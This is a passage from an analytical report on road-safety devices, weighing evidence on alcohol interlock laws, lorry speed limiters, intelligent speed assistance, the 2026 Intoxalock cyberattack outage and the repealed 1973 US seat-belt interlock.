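The 15% and 26% estimates differ partly because the two teams used different comparison states. Teoh and colleagues used states with no interlock requirement. Kaufman and Wiebe's 32 comparison states included many that already required interlocks for some offenders, since by Teoh's count only seven jurisdictions had no requirement in 2013. Teoh's figures imply a smaller gain when an all-offender law replaces a partial one, with 19% fewer impaired drivers than under a law for repeat offenders (0.74 ÷ 0.91) and 7.5% fewer than under a law that also covers high-alcohol first offenders (0.74 ÷ 0.80).

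The years each study covers also matter. McGinty's data begin in 1982, and drunk-driving deaths fell substantially between then and 1997, mostly before any state had an all-offender law. A model covering those years has to separate a modest effect of the laws from this much larger decline. The teams also disagree about when the laws began. Kaufman and Wiebe date the first all-offender law to 2004, while Teoh and colleagues count three jurisdictions that already had one in 2001.

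An estimate can also change a lot when one team reworks its own analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, employs Teoh and paid for his study. It announced the first results in *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* (2018). The reductions were 16% for all-offender laws, 8% for laws covering repeat and high-alcohol offenders, and a statistically insignificant 3% for laws covering only repeat offenders. IIHS later added a note to the page saying that the paper had been substantially revised in peer review and now included more years of data. The figures became 26%, 20% and 9%, and IIHS raised its estimate of the deaths that all-offender laws in every state would have prevented in 2016 from 543 to 714. The note does not separate the effect of the new data from that of the new analysis. Together, the changes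 in model and years moved the all-offender estimate by ten percentage points, so the published 26% is less firm than it looks.

Raw figures alone don't show whether interlock laws reduce impaired driving. In 2019, states with all-offender laws had 32 impaired drivers in fatal crashes for every 100 drivers in fatal crashes with no impaired driver. States with no requirement had 29, and states that covered repeat and high-alcohol offenders had 21. States with a worse drink-driving problem may be more likely to pass the strictest laws, so the researchers adjust for differences between states. The estimated benefit depends heavily on that adjustment.

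### Deterrence or leftover bias

The interlocks themselves cannot account for a 26% reduction. IIHS researchers studied Washington state, which extended its requirement to all offenders in 2004 and later tightened it. Only 38% of first offenders arrested in late 2012 installed an interlock. If the device cuts offending by about two-thirds while fitted, as the non-randomised studies suggest, offending across the whole group should fall by about 25% (0.38 × 0.67). The observed fall was 27%, with 5.6% of these drivers reoffending, compared with the 7.7% the researchers expected without the changes in the law.

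That fall is among drivers the police had already caught. Impaired drivers in fatal crashes also include people with no conviction, whose cars have no interlock. For the devices alone to reduce the total number of impaired drivers in fatal crashes by 26%, nearly all of those drivers would have to be under an interlock order. Even for an 8% fall, about a third would have to be under one.

The rest must come from general deterrence, where the threat of the penalty changes the behaviour of people who have not received it, or from bias that the models failed to remove. Teoh and colleagues favour deterrence as a possible explanation and cite a study of Nova Scotia, Canada, by Vanlaar and colleagues (2017). After the province introduced its interlock programme, alcohol-related charges, convictions and crashes fell across the whole population, including among people outside the programme. Deterrence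 would produce this pattern, but so would a wider crackdown on drunk driving.

The evidence is most consistent on the effect of extending a partial law to all offenders. Teoh's figures imply a reduction of about 7.5% compared with a law covering only repeat and high-alcohol offenders. McCartt and colleagues reported in 2013 that single-vehicle nighttime crashes per capita fell by 8% when Washington made the same change. It is reasonable to expect a reduction of about this size. The larger figure for a state that starts with no requirement is much less certain.

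### Lorry speed limiters in Europe

Governments introduced lorry speed limiters without collecting the data needed to evaluate them. Limiters should otherwise be easier to evaluate than alcohol interlocks, because a mandate applies to every heavy vehicle instead of only to convicted drivers.

In 1992 the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 92/6/EEC*, which required speed limiters on the heaviest lorries and buses. In 2002 the European Union extended the rule to goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses. The limiter holds goods vehicles to 90 km/h and buses to 100 km/h.

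The European Commission commissioned Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), which plotted fatal crashes involving lorries, per kilometre driven by lorries, in 15 European countries from 1995 onwards. The rate fell in an almost perfectly straight line, with no break between 2005 and 2007, when lighter vehicles got limiters. The sparse speed data also show no clear change, and most British lorries were already driving more slowly than the limiter allowed. The researchers could not test the effect of the earlier introduction of limiters on the heaviest vehicles, because no speed data went back far enough.

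This method could hardly have shown an effect. Limiters matter mainly on motorways, which accounted for only about 13% of fatal crashes involving heavy vehicles. Even a 9% cut in motorway crashes would lower the total by little more than 1%, which is too small to detect against a steep downward trend.

The researchers therefore calculated the effect from assumed speeds. In countries with a 90 km/h motorway limit for lorries, they assumed that lorries would average 90 km/h without limiters and 87 km/h with them, a fall of 3%. They then applied a formula from the road-safety researcher Elvik, in which fatal crashes vary with roughly the fourth power of average speed, so a 3% drop in speed means about 11% fewer fatal crashes (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Where the lorry limit is 80 km/h, the limiter affects only the worst speeders and the reduction is about 4%. Across the EU, the calculation gives 9% fewer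 fatal motorway crashes involving lorries and about 50 fewer deaths a year, counting both lorries and buses.

The result depends on how fast lorries would go without limiters, which nobody can observe. When the researchers assumed speeds 5 km/h higher, the estimated reduction in fatal crashes rose from 9% to 21%. The often-quoted 50 lives a year is therefore an estimate made after the fact from an assumed speed, and the crash records neither support nor contradict it.

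The evaluation also checked whether hauliers avoided the limiter by switching to vans, which the directive exempts. Some countries saw such a shift, but other regulations could explain it. The exemption's boundary is still under discussion, and the European Commission (2025) has proposed amending the directive as part of a package to remove regulatory obstacles to electric vans.

The British figure is more favourable. The crash involvement rate of speed-limited heavy lorries fell by 26% between 1993, when limiters became compulsory, and 2005. British officials concluded that limiters had played a significant part but acknowledged other possible causes. Lorry crash risk was falling across Europe for much of that time, so a before-and-after comparison probably overstates the limiters' effect.

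### Ontario and Quebec

The Canadian provinces of Ontario and Quebec made a cleaner test possible when both began requiring most heavy lorries to have a limiter set at 105 km/h or less on 1 January 2009. Transports Québec's *Les mesures de contrôle du limiteur de vitesse* (2009) says that the industry had six months to comply before Quebec began fining offenders between 350 and 1,050 Canadian dollars. The rule covers lorries built after 1994 that came with a limiter as standard, so most owners could comply by changing a setting.

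The Ontario Ministry of Transportation (2019) evaluated its own law requiring speed limiters in lorries. As Truckinginfo describes it, researchers compared collisions on high-speed highways in 2006–2008 with those in 2010–2012, leaving out the year the law took effect. Speed-related collisions in which the lorry driver was at fault fell by 73%. The equivalent collisions among drivers of other vehicles fell by 30%, according to Truck News' *Truck crashes down 73% in Ontario thanks to speed limiters*. If the lorry drivers' collisions would also have fallen by 30% without the law, the law reduced them by about 61% (1 − 0.27 ÷ 0.70).

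The percentage is based on small numbers. *Crash data before and after the Ontario province's speed limiter mandate*, an article in Overdrive, a magazine for American owner-drivers, reports 46 collisions before the law and 11 after it. It also notes that the 2008–09 recession cut traffic sharply. The control group corrects for this only if lorry and car traffic fell by the same proportion.

Overdrive's other criticism is harder to answer. Police officers decide whether to record speeding as the cause of a collision, and they know the law now caps lorries at 105 km/h. An officer who assumes a lorry could not have been speeding will record fewer such cases even if nothing has changed on the road. Comparing lorries with other vehicles cannot remove this bias, because the other vehicles have no limiter. The bias probably does not account for all of the three-quarters fall, but it could inflate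 the figure considerably.

The limiter also targets only a small share of truck crashes. Police recorded 70% of large-truck drivers in collisions in 2015 as driving properly, according to *Evaluation of the Road Safety Impact of Ontario's Speed Limiter Legislation*, a set of slides by the ministry's researchers, Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018). A cap on top speed can do little about most of those crashes.

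### American fleets with and without limiters

The United States does not require speed limiters, but many haulage firms voluntarily limit their lorries' speed to save fuel and tyres. *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), a study for the federal government, compared these firms with firms that did not limit speed. It was not a before-and-after study. It covered 20 firms from 2007 to 2009, with 15,866 crashes over 138,075 truck-years (one truck-year is one lorry in service for a year).

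Reviewers who did not know which firms used limiters read the crash files and picked out crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe, such as a lorry running into the vehicle ahead on a road with a limit of 60 mph or more. About 15% of crashes qualified. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between firms, the estimated rate of these crashes was 1.94 times as high without limiters as with them. The interval runs from 1.07 to 3.49, so the true ratio could be close to one.

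Total crashes showed no such gap. Averaged across firms and years, trucks with limiters had 11.2 crashes per 100 truck-years and those without had 9.1, a difference chance could easily explain. Hanowski and colleagues argue that this supports their conclusion, because if firms with limiters were simply more careful, they would have had fewer crashes of every kind.

The argument rules out one explanation, but differences in where the lorries drove could also explain the result. The researchers could not adjust for these differences because the firms could not supply consistent mileage figures. Firms whose lorries spend more time in towns would have fewer fast-highway crashes and more slow ones, with or without limiters. The data fit that pattern, since crashes that a limiter could not have affected were more common in the firms with limiters, at 9.6 per 100 truck-years against 6.2.

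### The objection about speed differences

Opponents argue that a limiter may cause crashes as well as prevent them. If lorries drive at 105 km/h while cars drive at 120, more cars come up behind lorries and change lanes to pass them. A limited lorry also has no spare speed for merging. When one limited lorry overtakes another, it can block a lane for a long way. A lorry at 90 km/h needs nearly five minutes and more than seven kilometres to gain 80 metres on one at 89 km/h.

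The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed American lorry drivers, makes this case in *Speed Limiters will Negatively Impact Safety* (2018). It argues that drivers speed because firms pay them by the mile and don't pay them while they wait to load, so changing their pay would remove the motive. A 2008 research synthesis from National Academies Press gives the objection some support, reporting that speeding and variation in speed between vehicles raise the risk of a crash, and that limiters create such variation. But it also reports that cars exceed the speed limit by more than lorries do, so some of the difference in speed would exist without limiters.

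Transport Canada, the federal transport department, tested the objection in a computer simulation of motorway traffic. According to a summary by Transport & Mobility Leuven, a 105 km/h limiter cut an index of crash risk by an average of 16% when traffic flowed freely. The benefit shrank as traffic grew heavier and as lorries made up more of it. Near the road's capacity, the limiter reduced safety, especially where vehicles were merging, so the model gives the objection some support, but only on crowded roads.

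The most direct evidence from real traffic comes from Ontario, where the ministry's researchers found no sign that lorry drivers had more collisions of other types after the law. The study could have missed a small increase, but a large one is unlikely. American data are less reassuring because firms with limiters did not have fewer crashes overall, but we can't draw a firm conclusion either way without mileage figures.

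### The US rule that never took effect

In 2006 the haulage industry group American Trucking Associations and the campaign group Road Safe America asked the US government to require speed limiters. FleetOwner, a trade magazine, reports that they proposed a cap of 68 mph (109 km/h). Federal agencies published a proposal in 2016 for vehicles over 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes) and sought public comment on caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that a 65 mph cap would save between 63 and 214 lives a year.

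According to CCJ's *Speed limiter mandate gets the axe* (2025), the first Trump administration shelved the speed limiter proposal, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) tried to revive it in 2022. Of the 15,638 comments on that attempt, more than 15,000 opposed the rule and about 300 gave it some support. The government abandoned both versions in July 2025.

FMCSA and NHTSA's *Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025) gives the agencies' reasons for withdrawing the proposed rule. The estimate of lives saved was based on the assumption that slower lorries would have less severe crashes. It left out any crashes the rule would prevent or cause, because the agencies had no reliable way to count them. They could not rule out a net increase from cars hitting slower lorries from behind. They also argued that automatic emergency braking, which is becoming more common in lorries,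 may prevent some of the same crashes. They discounted foreign results because other causes might explain them and because drivers and lorries differ between countries. There were also political reasons, including the administration's drive to cut regulation and the fact that more than half the states allow speeds above the proposed caps on some rural highways.

The agencies were right that the crash evidence was thin, but by 2025 it was stronger than in 2016. Ontario had published a study with a control group that found fewer speed-related collisions and no increase in others. In their withdrawal notice, the agencies dismissed foreign before-and-after studies as a group and did not discuss Ontario's by name.

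Recently built American heavy lorries already carry limiters, and the withdrawal leaves owners free to use them. Hanowski and colleagues found that between 60% and 80% of company fleets used them. According to OOIDA, independent owner-drivers typically do not.

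## Programme records: who gets the device, how often it is defeated and how it fails

Most people arrested for drunk driving in the United States do not install an alcohol interlock. Robertson, Barrett and Vanlaar (2022) found in state data for 2019 that 15% of those arrested and 42% of those convicted installed one, according to *Mandatory Ignition Interlock Devices for All Convicted DUI Offenders* (2025), a position paper by the non-profit Responsibility.org. If both figures count the same installations, about 36 of every 100 people arrested were convicted (0.15 ÷ 0.42), so of the 85 who did not install an interlock, about 64 were not convicted and 21 were.

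Estimates of coverage depend on whom researchers count. JLARC's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), an audit for Washington state's legislature, covered all 65,782 drivers who received an interlock requirement after a conviction between January 2018 and June 2025. By the end of that period, 27% had completed the requirement, 14% had a device in the car and 59% had never installed one. Other recent estimates of coverage in the state, using different methods, ranged from 24% to 33%.

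*Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023), a study for GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, looked at 266,036 offenders in Arkansas, Iowa, Tennessee and Washington. About a third had a recorded interlock installation. The researchers could not tell whether the others had no device or had one that the state had no record of.

Voluntary schemes reach a much smaller share of offenders. New Zealand introduced the alcohol interlock as an optional sentence in 2012. The Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* (2017) reports that in one year courts gave it to 228 of 11,692 eligible offenders, and only about half of them got the licence that let them drive with the device.

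| Group | Period | Share with an interlock |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested for drunk driving, US | 2019 | 15% |
| People convicted of drunk driving, US | 2019 | 42% |
| Drivers with an interlock requirement, Washington state | 2018 to mid-2025 | 41% |
| Offenders in four US states | 2016–2019 | 33% (recorded installations) |
| Eligible offenders, New Zealand | One year, early in the scheme | 2% sentenced to one, about 1% licensed to drive with one |

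### Why offenders go without

The *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, counts 37 states that let at least some offenders regain a licence without ever using an interlock, usually by waiting out a suspension. Washington's requirement never expires, so a convicted driver there must either complete a period with the device or give up driving for good. Even so, 59% of these drivers have not installed one.

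Some of those without a required interlock have stopped driving, and Washington does not ask them to declare it. Others have no car, or have lost their licence for another reason and could not drive legally even with a device. The rest drive illegally. According to JLARC, police typically catch them only after stopping the car for a different offence, so the risk of being caught may seem small.

An offender can also tell the court that he has no vehicle. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice cites research showing that when the alternative is home confinement, fewer offenders claim this and more install the device. That fits the high take-up in Hancock County, Indiana, where the judge threatened house arrest. New Zealand has since made the device compulsory for repeat and high-alcohol offenders, but only if their vehicle, address and licence status make installation practicable. The exemption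 is reasonable, but offenders can still claim to have no car.

Others avoid the device through a plea bargain. In Washington, drivers who pleaded guilty to alcohol-related reckless or negligent driving instead of drunk driving could avoid the interlock order. The share of first-time arrests that ended in such pleas grew greatly after the state extended the order to first offenders. IIHS calculates that excluding drivers who took these pleas raises the late-2012 installation rate among first offenders from 38% to 54%.

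Cost is the best-documented barrier to installation. In Washington a year with an interlock costs the driver about $2,700, and insurance and fines can raise the total to $5,000. Half of the drivers required to have one earn less than $28,000 a year, compared with a state median wage of $56,000. JLARC matched driving records to wage records for about 8,000 of these drivers and found that installation rose from 30% among the lowest earners to 74% among the highest. A statistical model that adjusted for travel time and the length of the requirement estimated a 44% chance of installation for a driver earning $25,000 and 78% for one earning $100,000.

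Distance to a service centre made almost no difference to whether drivers installed a device. Rural drivers lived 38 minutes away on average and urban drivers 10 minutes, but 40% of rural drivers and 41% of urban drivers installed one. Drivers with earlier convictions, whom the state most wants to reach, had about a fifth lower odds of installing one than first offenders. They face a requirement of five or ten years, compared with one year for first offenders.

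Cheaper devices might not close the income gap, because better-paid drivers are probably also more likely to own a car and to need it for work. The auditors could not measure either factor, and they had no wage data for people who were self-employed, unemployed or working in another state. As of 2017, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice had found no research on whether public funding raises take-up.

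Washington offers drivers financial assistance worth up to $1,372 a year, but only about 11% of those with a device receive it. Drivers who pay full price also pay $21 a month into the fund that covers this assistance. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2025, the state spent $14.5 million from the fund on assistance, and the legislature allocated another $15.7 million from it to other road-safety work, administration and studies.

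Checks on compliance are often weak. Nobody in Washington State is responsible for tracking how many drivers install the device. The State Patrol unit that investigates violations has one sergeant and three troopers. Manufacturers must report each installation and removal to the licensing department within 48 hours, but the department does not enforce the deadline, so a roadside officer may not know that a driver needs an interlock. When the State Patrol tried contacting drivers without a device in one county in 2025, it had to suspend its routine work on reported violations.

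Other states have similar problems. Barrett, Robertson and Vanlaar (2023) gathered information from 38 state programmes for *State of the Practice of State Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programs*. Thirty had an agency responsible for monitoring drivers, and two did no monitoring. Twelve said they often punished violations, and five said they rarely did.

### Which rules raised the rate

Washington best shows how the rules affect coverage, because it changed them four times in eight years. *Effects of Washington state's alcohol ignition interlock laws on DUI recidivism* (McCartt, Leaf and Farmer, 2018) followed people arrested between 1999 and 2012 and looked for shifts in the trend after each change.

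In July 2003 the job of issuing interlock orders moved from the courts to the licensing department. More repeat offenders then installed the device, probably because an order no longer depended on a particular judge. In June 2004 the state extended the orders to everyone convicted of drunk driving, and installation rose among first offenders. From January 2009 drivers could install an interlock instead of serving the automatic suspension that follows an arrest, and installation rose in both groups. IIHS's *Mandating ignition interlocks* (2026) estimates the gains at 6% from covering first offenders and 3% from each of the other two changes.

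The fourth change, in January 2011, required drivers to prove that they had used an interlock before they could get a full licence back. It did not raise the installation rate among first offenders, which appeared to fall slightly, although the drop could be due to chance (P = 0.087). The tougher conditions may have led some people to stop trying to get their licences back.

The 2009 change worked for both groups of offenders by making the interlock more attractive than the alternative. Letting offenders drive to work the next week with a device gives them a reason to install one, which a suspension they can ignore does not.

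McCartt and colleagues also estimated that each one-percentage-point rise in interlock installation was associated with a 0.06-point fall in the share of first offenders who reoffended within two years. Under their model, reoffending would have dropped from 5.6% to about 2% if all first offenders arrested in late 2012 had installed an interlock, instead of 38%. That extrapolation is optimistic because it assumes that the other 62% would respond to the device as the 38% did. Many of them had avoided it on purpose and could do so again by driving another car.

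### What the logs record

An interlock logs every test, so manufacturers hold a record of attempts to drive after drinking. MADD collects the number of blocked starts from the main manufacturers each year. In 2025 the devices blocked 2,656,155 attempts to start a car at a reading of 0.02 or above, including 336,883 at 0.08 or above.

MADD does not publish the number of devices, so its totals of blocked starts alone cannot show how often an average user is blocked. Barrett and colleagues estimate that 676,089 interlocks were in American vehicles at some point in 2018. If the number was similar in 2025, each device blocked about four starts on average that year. Assuming no device blocked more than one start at 0.08 or above, one device in two blocked such a start.

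Washington's records give a second estimate, of about six blocked starts per device in 2025. Interlocks in the state blocked 105,696 starts that year. About 1,900 drivers a month receive financial assistance there, and they make up 11% of drivers with a device, which implies roughly 17,000 devices in use at any time. The national figure is lower partly because Barrett and colleagues count every device that was in a car at any point in the year, even for only a few weeks.

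In New Zealand, where the device locks if it detects any alcohol, the logs recorded 989 blocked attempts. If about half of the 228 offenders sentenced to an interlock were driving with one, that is nearly nine blocked attempts per driver.

Not every blocked start prevents a drunk trip. About 87% of the American blocks in 2025 were at readings below 0.08, the legal limit for ordinary drivers in nearly every state. One person who tries the car several times in an evening adds several blocks to the total. A blocked driver may also borrow a friend's car, which the log does not record. The blocks do confirm that people with interlocks keep trying to drive after drinking, which supports the view that the device restrains drivers without changing their habits.

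Trends in the totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Blocked starts at 0.08 or above fell by 17% between 2023 and 2025. Users may have been drinking less before driving, or there may have been fewer users.

Missed retests and tampering are harder to count. Many states treat both as violations, along with covering the device's camera, skipping a service visit or asking someone else to blow, but MADD's tables include only blocked starts. A raw total of missed retests would also be hard to interpret because there are so many retests. At LifeSafer's figure of 500,000 retests a day, a 1% miss rate would add 5,000 missed retests to the logs daily, and a reviewer would have to separate the drunk drivers from those who had not noticed the signal.

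GHSA's researchers tried to estimate violations from late removals, which can suggest a violation because some states make offenders who break the rules keep the device for longer (compliance-based removal). The results make little sense as a measure of behaviour. Among drivers with a single offence, Arkansas had the highest share of late removals of the four states, at 42%, although it has no such rule. Early removals ranged from 1% in Tennessee to 77% in Iowa. Differences that large probably arise because states keep records differently and the researchers had to work out some of the required periods themselves. A late removal can also mean that the driver could not get an appointment.

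Lack of access to the data is part of the problem. Five states told Barrett and colleagues that the manufacturers owned the data, so programme staff could not use it. Researchers who get access can combine the sources. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Ignition Interlock Pilot Program Evaluation 2012* matched manufacturers' data with licensing records for drivers who got the device in 2009.

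Logs matter more when officials act on them. In GHSA's four-state study, 1.7% of drivers in Tennessee and 3.7% in Washington, which both have compliance-based removal, committed another offence after installing an interlock. The rates were 5.6% in Arkansas and 6.0% in Iowa, which do not have it. With only two states of each kind, the study cannot show whether the rule or some other difference between the states explains the gap. Intoxalock, a manufacturer that earns more when drivers keep the device longer, helped pay for the study.

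Florida requires drivers to undergo alcohol treatment after three violations, each consisting of two lockouts within four hours. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice reports a 2016 study by Voas and colleagues in which drivers who received this treatment reoffended 32% less than those who did not. The interlock's main contribution here was to identify who needed treatment.

### Tampering and the second car

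Interlock records can reveal that a driver tampered with the device or had a sober friend blow into it, but not that the driver used another car. The device can register a disconnection or a gap in the record, and 35 states now require extra features such as a camera, satellite positioning or live reporting. When the driver uses another car, the equipped car sits unused, just as it would if its owner had taken the bus.

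The second form could easily be the larger one. Of Washington's 65,782 drivers with a requirement, about 9,200 had a device in the car in June 2025 and about 38,800 had never installed one. If a quarter of those who never installed one still drove, they would outnumber the drivers with a device. MADD quotes an estimate from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators that 75% of people with a suspended licence keep driving. At that rate, there would be about three illegal drivers for every driver with an interlock. The estimate concerns suspended drivers in general, so the true ratio could be well below that. Still, a low tampering rate in the logs would not show that the rule was working, because the logs cover only drivers who have a device.

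Some drivers can also legally use a car without a device. Washington exempts employer-owned vehicles while the driver is using them for work, and 548 drivers had this exemption in June 2025.

Interlock users have less reason to tamper than owners who want one particular vehicle to run without its controls. Owners of diesel pickups in the United States, for example, sometimes remove the emission controls to get more power or avoid repairs, and driving a different truck would not serve that purpose. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 pickups in about a decade, or roughly 15% of those sold with them. The figure is approximate because the agency based it on investigations of companies that sold the parts and software, not on inspections of a random sample of trucks.

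Owners of speed-capped lorries and mopeds have a similar motive to tamper, because they want the vehicle to go faster. The pickup figure is therefore a better guide than the interlock logs to how they might behave, although tampering will also depend on how often officials inspect the vehicles and how much the owners stand to gain.

### Intelligent speed assistance in everyday use

The EU rules let drivers switch ISA off on each journey, so they do not need to tamper with it. It comes back on automatically for the next journey, and its accuracy affects how many drivers leave it on.

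Thatcham Research, a British centre that assesses vehicles for insurers, tested intelligent speed assist in three cars on real roads in 2026. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the worst car showed the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance driven and the best over 98.4%. The EU also assesses accuracy by distance. When Thatcham instead counted how often each car was right at the points where the limit changed, the scores fell to 74.3% and 90.3%.

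An error rate by distance and an error rate by changes of speed limit can differ and both be correct. Suppose a car passes 100 changes of limit in 200 km, misreads 26 of them and shows the wrong limit for 670 metres each time. It is wrong for about 17 km, or less than 9% of the distance, but at more than a quarter of the changes. Drivers most need the information when the limit changes, so the second measure is closer to their experience.

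All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. If a car's adaptive cruise control uses a false reading, the car may brake or accelerate sharply. A wrong warning from ISA is the counterpart of a false lockout from an interlock, but it happens far more often and the driver can stop it with a button.

Thatcham argues that repeated errors lead drivers to switch the system off. This is plausible, but Awan gives no figure for how many do, and the UK trials cannot provide one because their drivers could override the system only briefly. The safety effect of the EU mandate depends on that figure. If drivers switched ISA off for half of all journeys, the benefit would fall by at least half, and by more if the fastest drivers were the most likely to switch it off, as the overrides in the UK trials suggest.

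### The Intoxalock outage

The largest recent case of false lockout came from a failure at an interlock company, not in the cars. About 150,000 people in 46 states use interlocks made by Intoxalock, the trading name of Consumer Safety Technology in Iowa. On 14 March 2026, the company was hit by a cyberattack and shut down some of its systems as a precaution.

The devices kept working during the outage, so a sober driver whose device was not due for a service could start the car as usual. But the service centres needed the company's systems to calibrate a device, and an interlock that misses its calibration eventually stops the car from starting. The company told Gadget Review (*Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S*) that the drivers at risk were those whose calibration fell due from 14 March and those already locked out after a failed breath test,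 who needed a calibration before they could drive again.

Intoxalock (2026) posted updates on its website as the week went on:

- On 15 March it announced that it was investigating a security problem that affected its service.
- On 17 March it told customers that their devices were operating, and put off new installations until after 20 March.
- On 18 March it let service centres extend a device's deadline by ten days, and promised to refund towing costs. The extension did not apply in Michigan or Washington.
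- On 20 March it postponed installations again, until after 22 March.
- On the evening of 22 March it announced that installations, calibrations and support had resumed.

The disruption was worst in the four days before the extension. A driver whose device had locked could not drive to a service centre to have it unlocked. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) describes a repair shop in Maine where cars that would not start filled the car park for at least a week. Cars also stood idle for days at a business in Massachusetts.

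Some reports of the attack gave only the number of users, 150,000, and not the number stranded. The company said that those affected were not the majority of its customers but gave no exact total. The best guide is its estimate for Connecticut. According to Connecticut Public's *CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company* (2026), Intoxalock had about 6,000 customers in the state and believed that 7% to 10% of them, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration in the first week of the outage.

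The same share of all 150,000 users would be 10,500 to 15,000 people due for a calibration. Fewer would have been unable to drive, since some still had days left on the countdown and others got the extension in time. This is consistent with Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026), which put that number in the thousands.

The company's estimate may be low. Some Connecticut drivers must have their device calibrated every 25 to 30 days. If all Connecticut drivers had to, and the dates were spread evenly, about a quarter would have been due within a week. The national share would be lower because some other states allow longer intervals, such as up to 65 days in Washington. Washington also does not count days when a device is out of calibration toward the time a driver must serve, so a driver there who missed a visit and could not get an extension could have faced a longer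 requirement as well as a car that would not start.

The outage also prevented new customers from having a device installed for about a week, so people who were trying to comply could not drive. In Tennessee, the company warned that drivers with an extension who failed to return by 24 March might have to serve extra time or start the programme again.

Intoxalock said it would cover costs directly caused by the shutdown, but not the fee for the calibration that drivers still needed afterwards. Five customers filed separate lawsuits in federal court in Iowa in March. News From The States later reported that a potential class action was on hold until the company finished investigating the attack.

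## Surveys and political history: when the public accepts a compulsory device

In 1973 the US government required an interlock in nearly every new car, and Congress abolished the requirement about 14 months later. The device checked seat belts, not alcohol, but it is the best-documented case of a whole population living with cars that might not start. In 2021 Congress ordered another device for all new cars, this time to stop drunk drivers, and opponents are trying to block it before it is installed.

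### The seat-belt interlock

Carmakers have had to fit seat belts in cars sold in the United States since 1968, but few people wore them at first. *Buckling Up* (2004), a study by the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies, puts belt use before the interlock at 12% to 15%. NHTSA preferred "passive" protection, mainly the air bag, which needed no action from the driver. From January 1972 it let manufacturers choose between passive protection and a cheaper reminder, a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear without a belt. Nearly all chose the reminder. Drivers soon learned to silence it, often by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them.

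When it became clear that air bags would be late, NHTSA ordered an interlock as a stopgap. From 15 August 1973, a new car without passive protection would start only after the people in the front seats had sat down and then drawn out or fastened their belts. Buckling a belt beforehand no longer worked. A buzzer sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The Transportation Research Board found only one study of the interlock that NHTSA had funded beforehand, which compared drivers of rental cars. They wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips in cars with a light and buzzer, and 56% of trips in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

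The rental study also probably overstated how well the reminders worked, because people are less likely to tamper with a car they have to return. An earlier IIHS study of privately owned 1972 cars found that the buzzer made no significant difference to belt use.

### Belt use before and after

Once the interlock was on the road, it clearly worked better than the buzzer. A 1975 study observed drivers at 138 sites in six urban areas:

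| Model year and equipment | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

More drivers also wore the shoulder belt. Most belted drivers in the 1973 cars wore only the lap belt, whereas 48% of all drivers in the 1974 cars wore both belts. NHTSA's count in 19 cities, published in 1976, found a larger rise, from about 28% to about 67%.

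With the interlock, the share of drivers not wearing a belt fell from 72% to between 33% and 41%, a reduction of 43% to 54%. That is a large effect for a device that owners could disconnect, but it shrank with time. According to the Transportation Research Board, many motorists eventually disconnected the interlock or found a way around it, and never formed the habit of wearing a belt.

The board gives no measured share of owners who disabled the interlock. The belt counts offer a rough substitute, since every unbelted driver in a 1974 car had somehow got past it. At the time of the counts, 33% to 41% of drivers in these cars were unbelted. This differs from a tampering rate because some of these drivers had buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled, while some owners who had disconnected the device still wore their belts. The figure happens to be close to the third of rental drivers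 who had said they would disconnect it.

The hardware added to the resentment. Many motorists found the belts of the time clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors that detected whether a seat was occupied were unreliable. Even when the system worked correctly, the lockout could seem pointless, because drivers had to buckle up just to idle the engine or move the car a few metres.

### Congress bans the requirement

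Time's *SAFETY*, a 1974 news report, describes a House of Representatives impressed by the number of angry letters from constituents. Members voted 339 to 49 for an amendment that would end the interlock requirement and the buzzer, leaving only a dashboard warning light. The amendment would also have limited the government to requiring air bags, which were meant to replace the interlock, as an optional extra. Few members seemed to realise this during the debate.

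The final law, the U.S. Congress's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, dated 27 October 1974, barred any federal safety standard from requiring a seat-belt interlock or a continuous buzzer. It also barred NHTSA from accepting an interlock as one way for a manufacturer to meet a standard. The agency could still propose compulsory air bags, but the two houses of Congress gave themselves 60 days to veto such a rule.

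Congress also let any garage disable the interlocks already on the road. The same law prohibited dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling safety equipment but exempted the interlock and the buzzer. A dealer could switch off the interlock before the sale if the buyer asked.

### What replaced it

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. When the agency tested this reminder on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, almost the same as the 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The study found that a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up would have worked better, but the eight-second chime was still the federal requirement in 2004.

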